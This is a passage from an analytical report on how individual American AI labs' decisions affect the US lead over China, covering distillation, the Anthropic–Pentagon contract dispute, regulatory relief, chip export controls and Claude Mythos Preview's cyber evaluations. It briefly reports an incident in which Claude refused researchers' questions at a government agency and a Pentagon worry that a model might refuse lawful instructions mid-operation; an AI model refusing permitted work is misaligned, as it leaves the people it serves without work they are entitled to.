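A lab can reply that this argument ignores the lasting benefits of a release at home. Revenue from customers buys chips for the next model, and the lab can use their conversations to find where the current model fails and to train later ones. If a release speeds up later American work, the gain does not disappear after four weeks.

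This is a serious objection. In Gan's equation, a lasting increase in the pace of American research would widen the gap permanently, while a one-off improvement in the American frontier would fade as followers copied it. It seems doubtful that a few more weeks of sales from one early release would fund a lasting increase. The lab would take some of those sales from other American labs, which would then have less to spend. The leading labs are also not yet profitable, so their spending depends on investors as well as current sales. The objection is much stronger for a lab that routinely releases months later than its rivals, because it could lose both customers and investors.

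The value of user data is easier to believe. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly to attract developers whose sessions it could replay through Claude to make training data. But Chinese labs can benefit from US labs' user data too. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. US models can also help Chinese labs earn revenue. In one ten-day period, the Chinese lab Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude.

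### How much of a Chinese model comes from American ones

Whether a release widens or narrows the gap depends most on how much Chinese labs gain from each public American model, and no one has measured that well. The US agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese labs' strategy. O'Neill thinks such claims go too far, and The Indian Express concludes that Chinese firms have probably distilled American systems but that exactly what they did is unclear. ChinaTalk's estimate of six and a half months and Gan's 80% are both calculated from assumptions. They also cover different things, since Gan's figure includes every kind of learning from the leader.

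The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the data collected from American models, and compare the scores. Only the Chinese labs could run this test on the data they actually collected. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own experiments using fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it does not say how large they were. Similar phrasing in two models' answers is weak evidence because it cannot show how much of one model's capability came from the other.

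A slowdown in Chinese progress soon after Anthropic introduced its new defences would not by itself show that distillation had mattered a great deal, because the tighter chip-rental rules that autumn could also have caused it. And if distillers moved to OpenAI, the defences reduced the supply of data much less than Anthropic's figures suggest.

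## Does one company's defense deal change military advantage?

A defense contract changes who uses a lab's model and for what. Signing it doesn't itself improve the model, so the best American score on the ECI and the capability gap with China stay the same. Any benefit is therefore in military advantage, meaning what American forces can do with AI compared with what Chinese forces can do.

A contract could still help a lab build better models later if it brought in useful data or a lot of money. Anthropic's military work is unlikely to provide much data. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company cannot see the prompts the military sends to Claude. The work also brings in little money by the standards of frontier labs.

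### From contract to use

A model has to go through several steps before it helps anyone in uniform:

1. The lab and the military agree on terms of access, often through a contractor that already supplies the software.
2. The government checks the company and the computers that will hold the model. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret clearance.
3. Engineers connect the model to the data and programs that units already use.
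4. Staff learn what the model does well and where it fails.
5. Analysts and commanders use it for real work. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

The lab's decision mainly affects the first step, and the military and its contractors do most of the later work. The Defense Department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it, so forces may be using an older model than the public has.

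Slow adoption can cancel out a lead in capability. Suppose American labs are seven months ahead, but American forces take 12 months to put a new model to use and Chinese forces take four. Chinese forces would then have the capability 11 months after American labs developed it, a month before American forces. A deal that got a good model to American forces several months sooner would help them more than adding a few weeks to the labs' lead. But the deal would save those months only if no other lab would have supplied an equally good model in the meantime.

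### The 2025 awards

The Defense Department planned to have several suppliers. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The labs were to help develop AI agents for military, intelligence and office work. The announcement also listed other ways for staff to access commercial models, including an Army workspace and the Maven Smart System, a platform for analysing battlefield data.

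A ceiling is the most the government may pay, so the labs could receive less. Anthropic's award covered two years, so it averaged at most $100 million a year. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. At those rates, the whole award equals a little over two days of revenue or four days of computing and infrastructure spending. Even in the first half of 2025, when the company's revenue was $1.16 billion, six months of the award, if spread evenly, would have equaled at most about 4% of revenue.

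The award was also small relative to the other labs' budgets, and none of the four labs needed it to stay at the frontier. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year, so $200 million was 2% of one year's sales. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest about $85 billion that year, more than 400 times the award. xAI was much smaller, but Bloomberg reported that it was spending about $1 billion a month, or $200 million every six days.

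### Why the labs changed their rules

Several labs had to change their own rules before taking on defense work. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it still prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It did not cite competition with China as a reason. But in December, when OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones, the two companies warned in their announcement that the United States could lose its technological edge in a race with China.

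Meta's terms for Llama had also prohibited military use. In November 2024, Meta opened the models to US defense agencies and their contractors, arguing that American open models should become the world standard ahead of Chinese ones. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted a Llama model for military use. Because anyone could download Llama, Chinese researchers could ignore Meta's ban while American forces that followed the rules were restricted by it. Lifting the ban removed this disadvantage for American forces, although they could already buy stronger closed models from other companies.

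In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

The pledge dated from 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, which may have delayed the programme, but the Pentagon continued it with other companies. Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System that CDAO listed in 2025.

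When the labs explained these changes, they did not estimate how much military advantage their participation would add. The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, provides better evidence because the department tried to replace a supplier it was already using.

### What Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use and accept "all lawful uses".

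Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. Both had always been part of Anthropic's terms for military users, and the company said that, to its knowledge, they had never affected a government mission. Its terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

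Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a television interview that Anthropic would not allow battlefield management or weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). A refusal that broad would affect a much larger share of military work than the two restrictions would, but the California court found that the final disagreement was about those two.

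Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats imply different views of how replaceable Claude was, since a government has little reason to force a company to supply something it can easily buy elsewhere.

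Anthropic still refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

### How long it took to replace Claude

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Axios had reported that week that xAI had also agreed to make its Grok model available on classified systems, where Claude had until then been the only frontier model. OpenAI's best model scored almost as high as Anthropic's on the ECI at the time, so the Pentagon did not have to settle for a much weaker general model, although the index does not measure military tasks.

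A new contract does not immediately put a model to work. Suppose the replacement needs *R* months to reach everyday use and the old supplier stays for *P* months. Forces then go without a model for R − P months, or have no interruption if R is smaller than P. With a six-month phase-out:

| Time the replacement needs | Time without a model |
|---|---|
| 4 months | None |
| 9 months | 3 months |
| 18 months | 12 months |

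The 18-month case assumes that a new supplier would need as long as Anthropic's vetting took. This is probably too pessimistic for OpenAI and xAI, which had held Pentagon awards since 2025. But without a phase-out, there would be a four-month interruption even if replacement took only four months.

Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed, which made an interruption less likely. A lab that refuses new terms but helps with the handover therefore does much less harm than one that leaves at once. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military continued to use Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed.

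On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave military organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives a later deadline of 30 September, seven months after Trump's order. The legal dispute is as plausible a reason for the extra month as technical difficulties. Asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not for war activities or for its supply chain. His answer does not rule out its use for other work.

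The department has not published a comparison of how well its staff worked before and after the change. A replacement can be available on time and still be worse for months, because people have to rewrite their instructions, check the results and learn where the new model fails. The official deadlines for removing Claude therefore do not show how long it took to recover what Claude had provided.

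### What the dispute cost

There is no public estimate of what it would cost the military to switch from Claude to other models. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* describes Claude as deeply embedded in military systems and quotes an analyst who expected its removal to be "painful". The work would include connecting and testing new models and retraining staff, and contractors that had built Claude into their products would have to do much the same.

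There are more figures for Anthropic's losses, but they come from the company. Anthropic told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its share prospectus, the company also warned of serious damage to its reputation and of customers delaying purchases, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

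Anthropic kept growing despite these losses. It earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Growth had slowed, but thezvi attributes this mainly to stronger rivals and problems with Anthropic's own models. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, about 400 times the ceiling of its 2025 award. Losing the military as a customer therefore probably did not slow its research much.

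Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic could have done far more damage to the American frontier than Anthropic's refusal itself. Amazon sells cloud services to the Pentagon, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. If Amazon and other contractors had complied, Anthropic could have lost much of the computing power it needs to train models.

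The disruption from removing Claude complicates any estimate of the refusal's marginal effect. It counts as part of that effect because the government removed Claude in reaction to the refusal. But the government could have kept using Claude for everything except the two prohibited uses, or chosen another supplier without punishing Anthropic. Most of the disruption came from its decision to exclude the company completely, so it would be misleading to attribute all of it to the two contract restrictions.

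### The Pentagon's case for excluding Anthropic

The Pentagon argues that a supplier's restrictions create uncertainty even for work they allow. A commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that it will not refuse an instruction and that its maker will not object halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. If so, one company's terms could matter even when the prohibited uses are rare.

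The courts disagreed about how well this concern applied to Anthropic. Hegseth had issued orders under two laws, and the company challenged them separately. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the first order and the wider ban. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not change or shut down Claude once the military had installed it.

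In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other order. The law behind that order does not require the supplier to have hostile intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation.

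Both incidents look less serious in Judge Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The objection was a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software supplier, and Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object. The Pentagon's general concern about reliability is reasonable, but these incidents are weak evidence that Claude would have failed in an operation.

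The appeals court's ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while the California injunction still blocks the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case.

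### When one supplier matters

The dispute suggests that how easily the Pentagon can replace a lab depends on when the lab withdraws. In early 2026, Anthropic was hard to replace because other labs did not yet have working models on classified networks. If it had withdrawn without notice during the Iran war, American forces could have lost a useful tool for months. Once the Pentagon routinely uses several approved models, the same withdrawal should do much less harm. Whatever the labs decide, the department can limit its dependence on any one of them by keeping at least two suppliers ready.

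A lab can also be hard to replace in one field. While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Claude Mythos Preview for finding software flaws. The California court cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", which suggests the government found it harder to replace than Anthropic's general models.

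The effect would also grow if several labs refused together. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google employees filed in a personal capacity. If OpenAI and Google had kept the same two restrictions as Anthropic, xAI would have been the only 2025 award winner left for those uses. Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon little difficulty partly because OpenAI was willing to make a deal.

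### What Chinese forces can use

The Chinese military can use many of China's best models without a contract, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights. It can also use American open-weight models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Chinese military's leading research academy, had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Their paper shows that they had access to the model, but not that any military unit used ChatBIT.

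Evidence about DeepSeek is more recent but still incomplete. In June 2025, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and related organisations. Reuters could not independently verify the claims. Procurement records can show that military buyers want a model, but not how well they have integrated it or whether it works in combat.

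Even with open-weight models, Chinese forces still need secure computers, suitable data, trained staff and enough chips. American forces can also download open-weight models if closed labs refuse to supply theirs, although the best open ones are now Chinese and the Pentagon would have good reason to distrust them. An American lab's defense deal doesn't reduce Chinese access to AI models, so its effect on military advantage depends on how much it improves what American forces can do.

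A deal could also affect how Chinese planners see the United States, but perhaps not by much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, although AlphaGo was not a military system. If Chinese planners still think this way, they may assume that the US military can use any American lab's best model, whether or not that lab has signed a contract.

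## Does a regulatory exemption for one lab matter, compared with chips and national rules?

A defense deal changes who uses a model, but lighter regulation could make the model itself better. A lab with fewer rules to follow might get more training data, more electricity or an earlier start. How much this adds to the lead over China depends partly on who gets the relief:

- **One company.** A permit or waiver for a single data centre helps only its owner. If that lab is behind its American rivals, the US frontier doesn't move.
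- **All US developers.** A federal law overriding state AI laws would help every American lab at once.
- **No American lab directly.** Export controls and other national policies towards China change the lead by slowing Chinese labs.

Companies mostly ask for relief that would cover the whole industry, even when they submit the request alone. The lab's own decision is then only whether to lobby. If the new rule would add *E* months to the lead, and the lab's lobbying raises the chance of its adoption by Δp, the expected effect is:

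marginal effect = Δp × E

For example, if a rule would add one month and the lobbying raises the chance of its adoption by five percentage points, the expected gain is a day and a half. Nobody can measure this increase in probability (Δp) well, but it is probably small when several companies are asking for the same thing.

### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments, according to Mintz (2025), a law firm. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. His main requests were:

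1. **Federal preemption**, meaning that federal law would override state law. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. He proposed that companies joining a voluntary federal partnership should be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was California's SB 1047, which the state's governor had already vetoed.
2. **Fair use**, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Lehane argued that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".
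3. **Faster construction**, including a possible national security waiver from environmental review and priority orders for turbines and transformers.
4. **Faster government approval.** Security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. A temporary waiver could let agencies use new AI services about 12 months earlier.

Almost none of this was for OpenAI alone. Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that Google also asked for looser copyright rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Google's request for preemption and Anthropic's call to remove regulatory barriers to rapid AI deployment. Lehane did suggest that a fast track for government approval could require a model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. That would favour frontier labs over small companies, but it would not give OpenAI an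 advantage over Google.

### What the government granted

OpenAI did not get preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. This is weaker than preemption because an executive order cannot cancel a state law. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, is due to take effect in January 2027.

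The courts have done more on copyright than the White House has. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about as much as it spent on computing and infrastructure in an average month of early 2026. Other judges have been less favourable to AI developers, so the law is still unsettled.

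OpenAI was more successful on construction. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, but the order applied to any qualifying developer, including OpenAI's rivals.

The largest specific time saving in the submission was the 12 months that Lehane hoped to cut from government approval. This would have let civil servants and soldiers use a model sooner without making the model any better. Earlier use could still be valuable, but here too several suppliers would benefit.

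### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a clearer case of relief for one company. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips there in about four months. The local grid could not supply enough power so quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air-quality permits. Local officials accepted this on the grounds that the turbines were temporary. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted as many as 35 turbines and argued that the law allowed no such exemption.

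In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, enough to run about 175,000 H100s at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. A new substation had begun supplying 150 megawatts from the grid two months earlier. The turbines therefore let xAI use much of its computing power up to ten months sooner than it could have on grid power alone.

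Starting ten months early probably helped xAI build Grok 3 and Grok 4. But xAI set no American record on the ECI between January 2025 and June 2026, so its models added nothing to the measured US lead. If xAI had waited for the grid, Nvidia could also have sold some of the chips to another American lab. People breathed the exhaust from the early start, with no visible gain in the US lead.

The same favour could matter more for a lab in first place. To estimate how much more, we need to convert computing power into months of progress.

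### Scott Alexander's estimate of the cost of safety rules

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, attempted this conversion in November 2025. He put the US advantage in computing power at about tenfold and its value at one to two years of lead. He then estimated the cost of the main safety bills, which would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities:

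1. Two non-profits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, have combined budgets of about $20 million a year by his estimate. He allowed $25 million for a lab to repeat their work.
2. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about a thousandth.
3. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of about 1%.
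4. He added another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

A 2% rise in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. Alexander did not convert this into time, but his figures allow it. Lehane describes a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, which means that each doubling of computing power brings about the same improvement. If *L* is the lead that a tenfold advantage provides, and *c* is the proportional rise in costs, then:

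lost lead = L × log₁₀(1 + c)

If L is between 12 and 24 months, a rule that adds 2% to the cost of training reduces the lead by three to six days. Alexander concedes that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a 10% increase would reduce the lead by two weeks to a month. He also considers ten rules that each add 10%, which would together double the cost of training and reduce the lead by about four to seven months. Regulation could therefore matter if it became far heavier than the bills he examined.

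### Are his inputs right?

Other estimates of the computing advantage are similar. Anthropic cites a study that estimates it at about elevenfold if Washington tightens its controls, and ChinaTalk's analysis uses an IFP estimate of sixteenfold. IFP's figures imply that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months, slightly below Alexander's range, so the number of days lost could be a little lower than his figures suggest.

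His guess that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to train looks too high, since Anthropic, at its early 2026 rate of spending, pays about $18 billion a year for all its computing and infrastructure. But $25 million of testing is 0.14% of $18 billion, and ten times that amount is 1.4%, so the estimate of 1 to 2% still holds if we compare testing with a lab's annual spending.

Delay is a more serious problem than expense, because a rule that costs little can still take a lot of time. A mandatory four-week review before every release would reduce the average US lead by about 23 days if it applied to all five labs, several times the effect of a 2% rise in costs. Chinese labs face such reviews too. Abiri reports that Baidu, the search company, had to hold back ERNIE Bot for about six months during a government security assessment, though most leading Chinese models later got through within weeks. The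 gap depends on the difference between the two countries' delays, so a strict American rule reduces the US lead less if China has a similar one.

Alexander also thinks safety rules could increase the lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect model weights from theft, and tracking chips for safety purposes would make smuggling harder. He has no estimate for either effect, but preventing the theft of one leading model could be worth more than a few days of lead.

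### State-by-state compliance and lost training data

OpenAI's strongest objection to state rules is that many small costs can add up. If all 50 states imposed separate duties that each added 1%, costs would rise by half and the lead would shrink by two to four months. This case is extreme because most bills never pass, and many of the 781 did not concern training frontier models. The California and New York laws also require similar documents and tests, so a lab can reuse much of its work. The objection would be stronger if states began to require incompatible tests or separate approvals.

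State laws can also slow adoption without affecting the best models. Alexander cites Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would have required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their AI systems every year for discrimination. He thinks such laws could help China more than safety rules do, because China hopes to gain its advantage by applying AI widely.

Lehane's argument about copyrighted data is harder to dismiss, because Alexander's estimate covers only safety rules. If American labs had to remove every copyrighted work they had no licence for, their models could become much worse, and Chinese labs might not face the same restriction. We cannot convert this loss into months without knowing how much each kind of data contributes to a model.

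Without a new exemption, however, labs can still buy books, negotiate licences and defend their use of data in court, as they already do. Losing some data would also make American models less useful to the Chinese labs that distill them. Lehane is probably right that a complete loss of fair use would matter to the whole industry, but it does not follow that a favour to OpenAI would change America's lead.

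### Do leads gained by deregulation last?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulation is not worthwhile even if it speeds up American labs. To be worthwhile, it would have to produce a durable lead, remove rules that actually slow development, and bring more security than danger, and he thinks it does none of these.

He cites the Arena leaderboard as evidence that leads do not last. The best American model's advantage there fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This is weak evidence because Arena measures voters' preferences. The American lead has not collapsed in the same way on the ECI, because American labs have kept releasing better models as Chinese labs matched the old ones.

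His argument is therefore strongest against temporary relief, such as a waiver that lets a lab finish one model a month early. Supporters of deregulation need to show that lifting a particular rule would permanently speed up American research, but OpenAI's submission contains no estimate of this effect.

Abiri also argues that good rules can speed up innovation. For example, companies in a British programme for testing financial products under supervision got approval 40% faster than usual, though companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from those that don't. Most of his examples come from finance, cars and medicine. They show that regulation need not slow an industry down, but they are weak evidence of how specific AI rules would affect frontier labs.

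### How much do chip controls matter?

According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the United States tightened its year-old chip controls in 2023 to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through overseas affiliates, and many of them then rented computing power in South-East Asia. Others used smuggled chips. Prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to Anthropic's *2028* paper.

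In July 2025 the White House loosened its chip controls, again allowing Nvidia to sell the H20, a weaker chip, in China. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow services and usage limits at Chinese labs before that decision. A chip shortage can therefore restrict how many people use a model even after a lab has trained it.

Abandoning the controls could have the largest effects. Alexander cites IFP projections in which selling advanced chips to China would reduce the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. Under the formula above, a drop from tenfold to twofold would eventually shorten the lead by about 8 to 17 months. This estimate is rough because the projections cover chips added in one year, and China's existing stock would change more slowly. But it is at least 40 times the effect of the safety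 rules Alexander examined.

### The rules of November 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of the rental loophole in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers linked data centres and access through intermediaries. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

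BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips

xAI started in Memphis with more than 130 times as many, so the threshold is low enough to catch any large training run. The rule took effect on 19 November, but operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports. BIS will decide each case separately, so the effect depends on how many licences it grants.

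IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If China lost remote access, a tenfold American advantage in computing power would rise to 13-fold, worth one and a half to three months of lead. If it lost the smuggled chips as well, the advantage would rise to 18-fold, worth three to six months. These estimates assume perfect enforcement and no replacement chips.

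Individual Chinese labs could face longer delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may delay it until early 2027 or later, partly because distillation has become harder.

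A six-month delay at Moonshot would not necessarily put China six months further behind, because other Chinese labs could make up some of the difference, as American labs usually do when one of them is delayed. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers also train on domestic hardware. Alibaba has a chip stockpile that would limit the disruption, according to Hindustan Times. But unlike a mistake by one lab, a chip rule affects many Chinese labs at once, so fewer of them can make up for a delayed rival.

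### Why the effect could shrink

Enforcement is the most immediate uncertainty. Chinese companies may rent computing power through intermediaries in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe. The rule could also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had supported a bill to give it that authority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

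The controls may also help China's chip industry in the long run. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that they had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but encouraged a national effort to replace American chips (Chan 2026). Domestic chips made up 41% of China's market in 2025, and the bank UBS expects them to make up almost 90% in 2028. But China could still be short of chips if the total supply is small. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

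### Anthropic's claim of a 12- to 24-month lead

Anthropic's *2028* paper predicts a lead of 12 to 24 months if chip controls are tightened and distillation ends. It doesn't show how it reached that figure, but we can compare it with the estimates above. The usual lead is about seven months. Ending offshore rental and smuggling could add three to six months, and ending distillation could add up to six and a half by ChinaTalk's estimate, which would bring the total to about 17 to 20 months.

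That is within Anthropic's range, but it assumes both policies work perfectly. If they were half as effective, the lead would be 12 or 13 months. The gains may also overlap, since a lab with fewer chips can make less use of distilled data. We therefore find the lower end of Anthropic's range believable and the upper end optimistic.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies, which would weaken its Chinese competitors without reducing its own access to chips. A lab can protect its own models from distillation and lobby for tighter chip controls, but only the government can impose those controls. If Anthropic is right about what determines the lead, a regulatory favour to one lab matters little by comparison.

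The table compares these policies with an exemption and a release delay. A plus sign means a larger US lead, and the confidence rating refers to the size of the effect. The chip estimates are the least precise, but even the smallest of them exceeds our largest estimate for an exemption.

| Change | Effect on the US lead, in months | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's use of turbines in Memphis | About 0 | Medium |
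| An exemption that gives the leading lab 10% more computing power | +0.5 to +1 | Low |
| Relief for all US labs from safety rules that add 2% to costs | +0.1 to +0.2 | Medium |
| Guaranteed fair use for all US labs | Unknown | None |
| One lab releases its models four weeks later | 0 to −0.5 | Medium, for release dates only |
| Complete end to China's offshore rental of chips | +1.5 to +3 | Low |
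| Complete end to both offshore rental and smuggling | +3 to +6 | Low |
| Large-scale sales of advanced chips to China | −8 to −17 | Low |

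## When could one lab's decision shift the gap a great deal?

The effects estimated so far are small mainly because several American labs have had similar models and have sold them soon after completion. One lab's decision could matter much more if the lab is far ahead in one field, if AI begins to speed up AI research, or if rivals copy what the lab does. It could also matter more if someone steals the lab's model or if few labs remain at the frontier.

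### A lead in one field

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations because it feared that others would use the model for hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

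Anthropic expected other companies to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after 16 days. By the end of April, AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 finished the same network in two of ten attempts, which it later revised to three.

GPT-5.5 was a little further behind Mythos Preview than those results suggest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the network in six of ten attempts and completed a second network that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits, the code that turns a known flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos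 Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

After adjusting for release dates, Anthropic's margin over OpenAI equaled about three and a half months of normal progress in writing exploits. The 90% ranges overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), so the true margin could be much smaller. On the general index, by contrast, Anthropic contributed nothing to the US lead that spring. Meta was no substitute for Anthropic either. On the security firm Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, while Meta's Muse Spark, released a day later, never succeeded.

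### What the Mythos lead was worth

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 major organisations, such as Microsoft and Apple, disclosed each month. The monthly record before Mythos was about 490, and the count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

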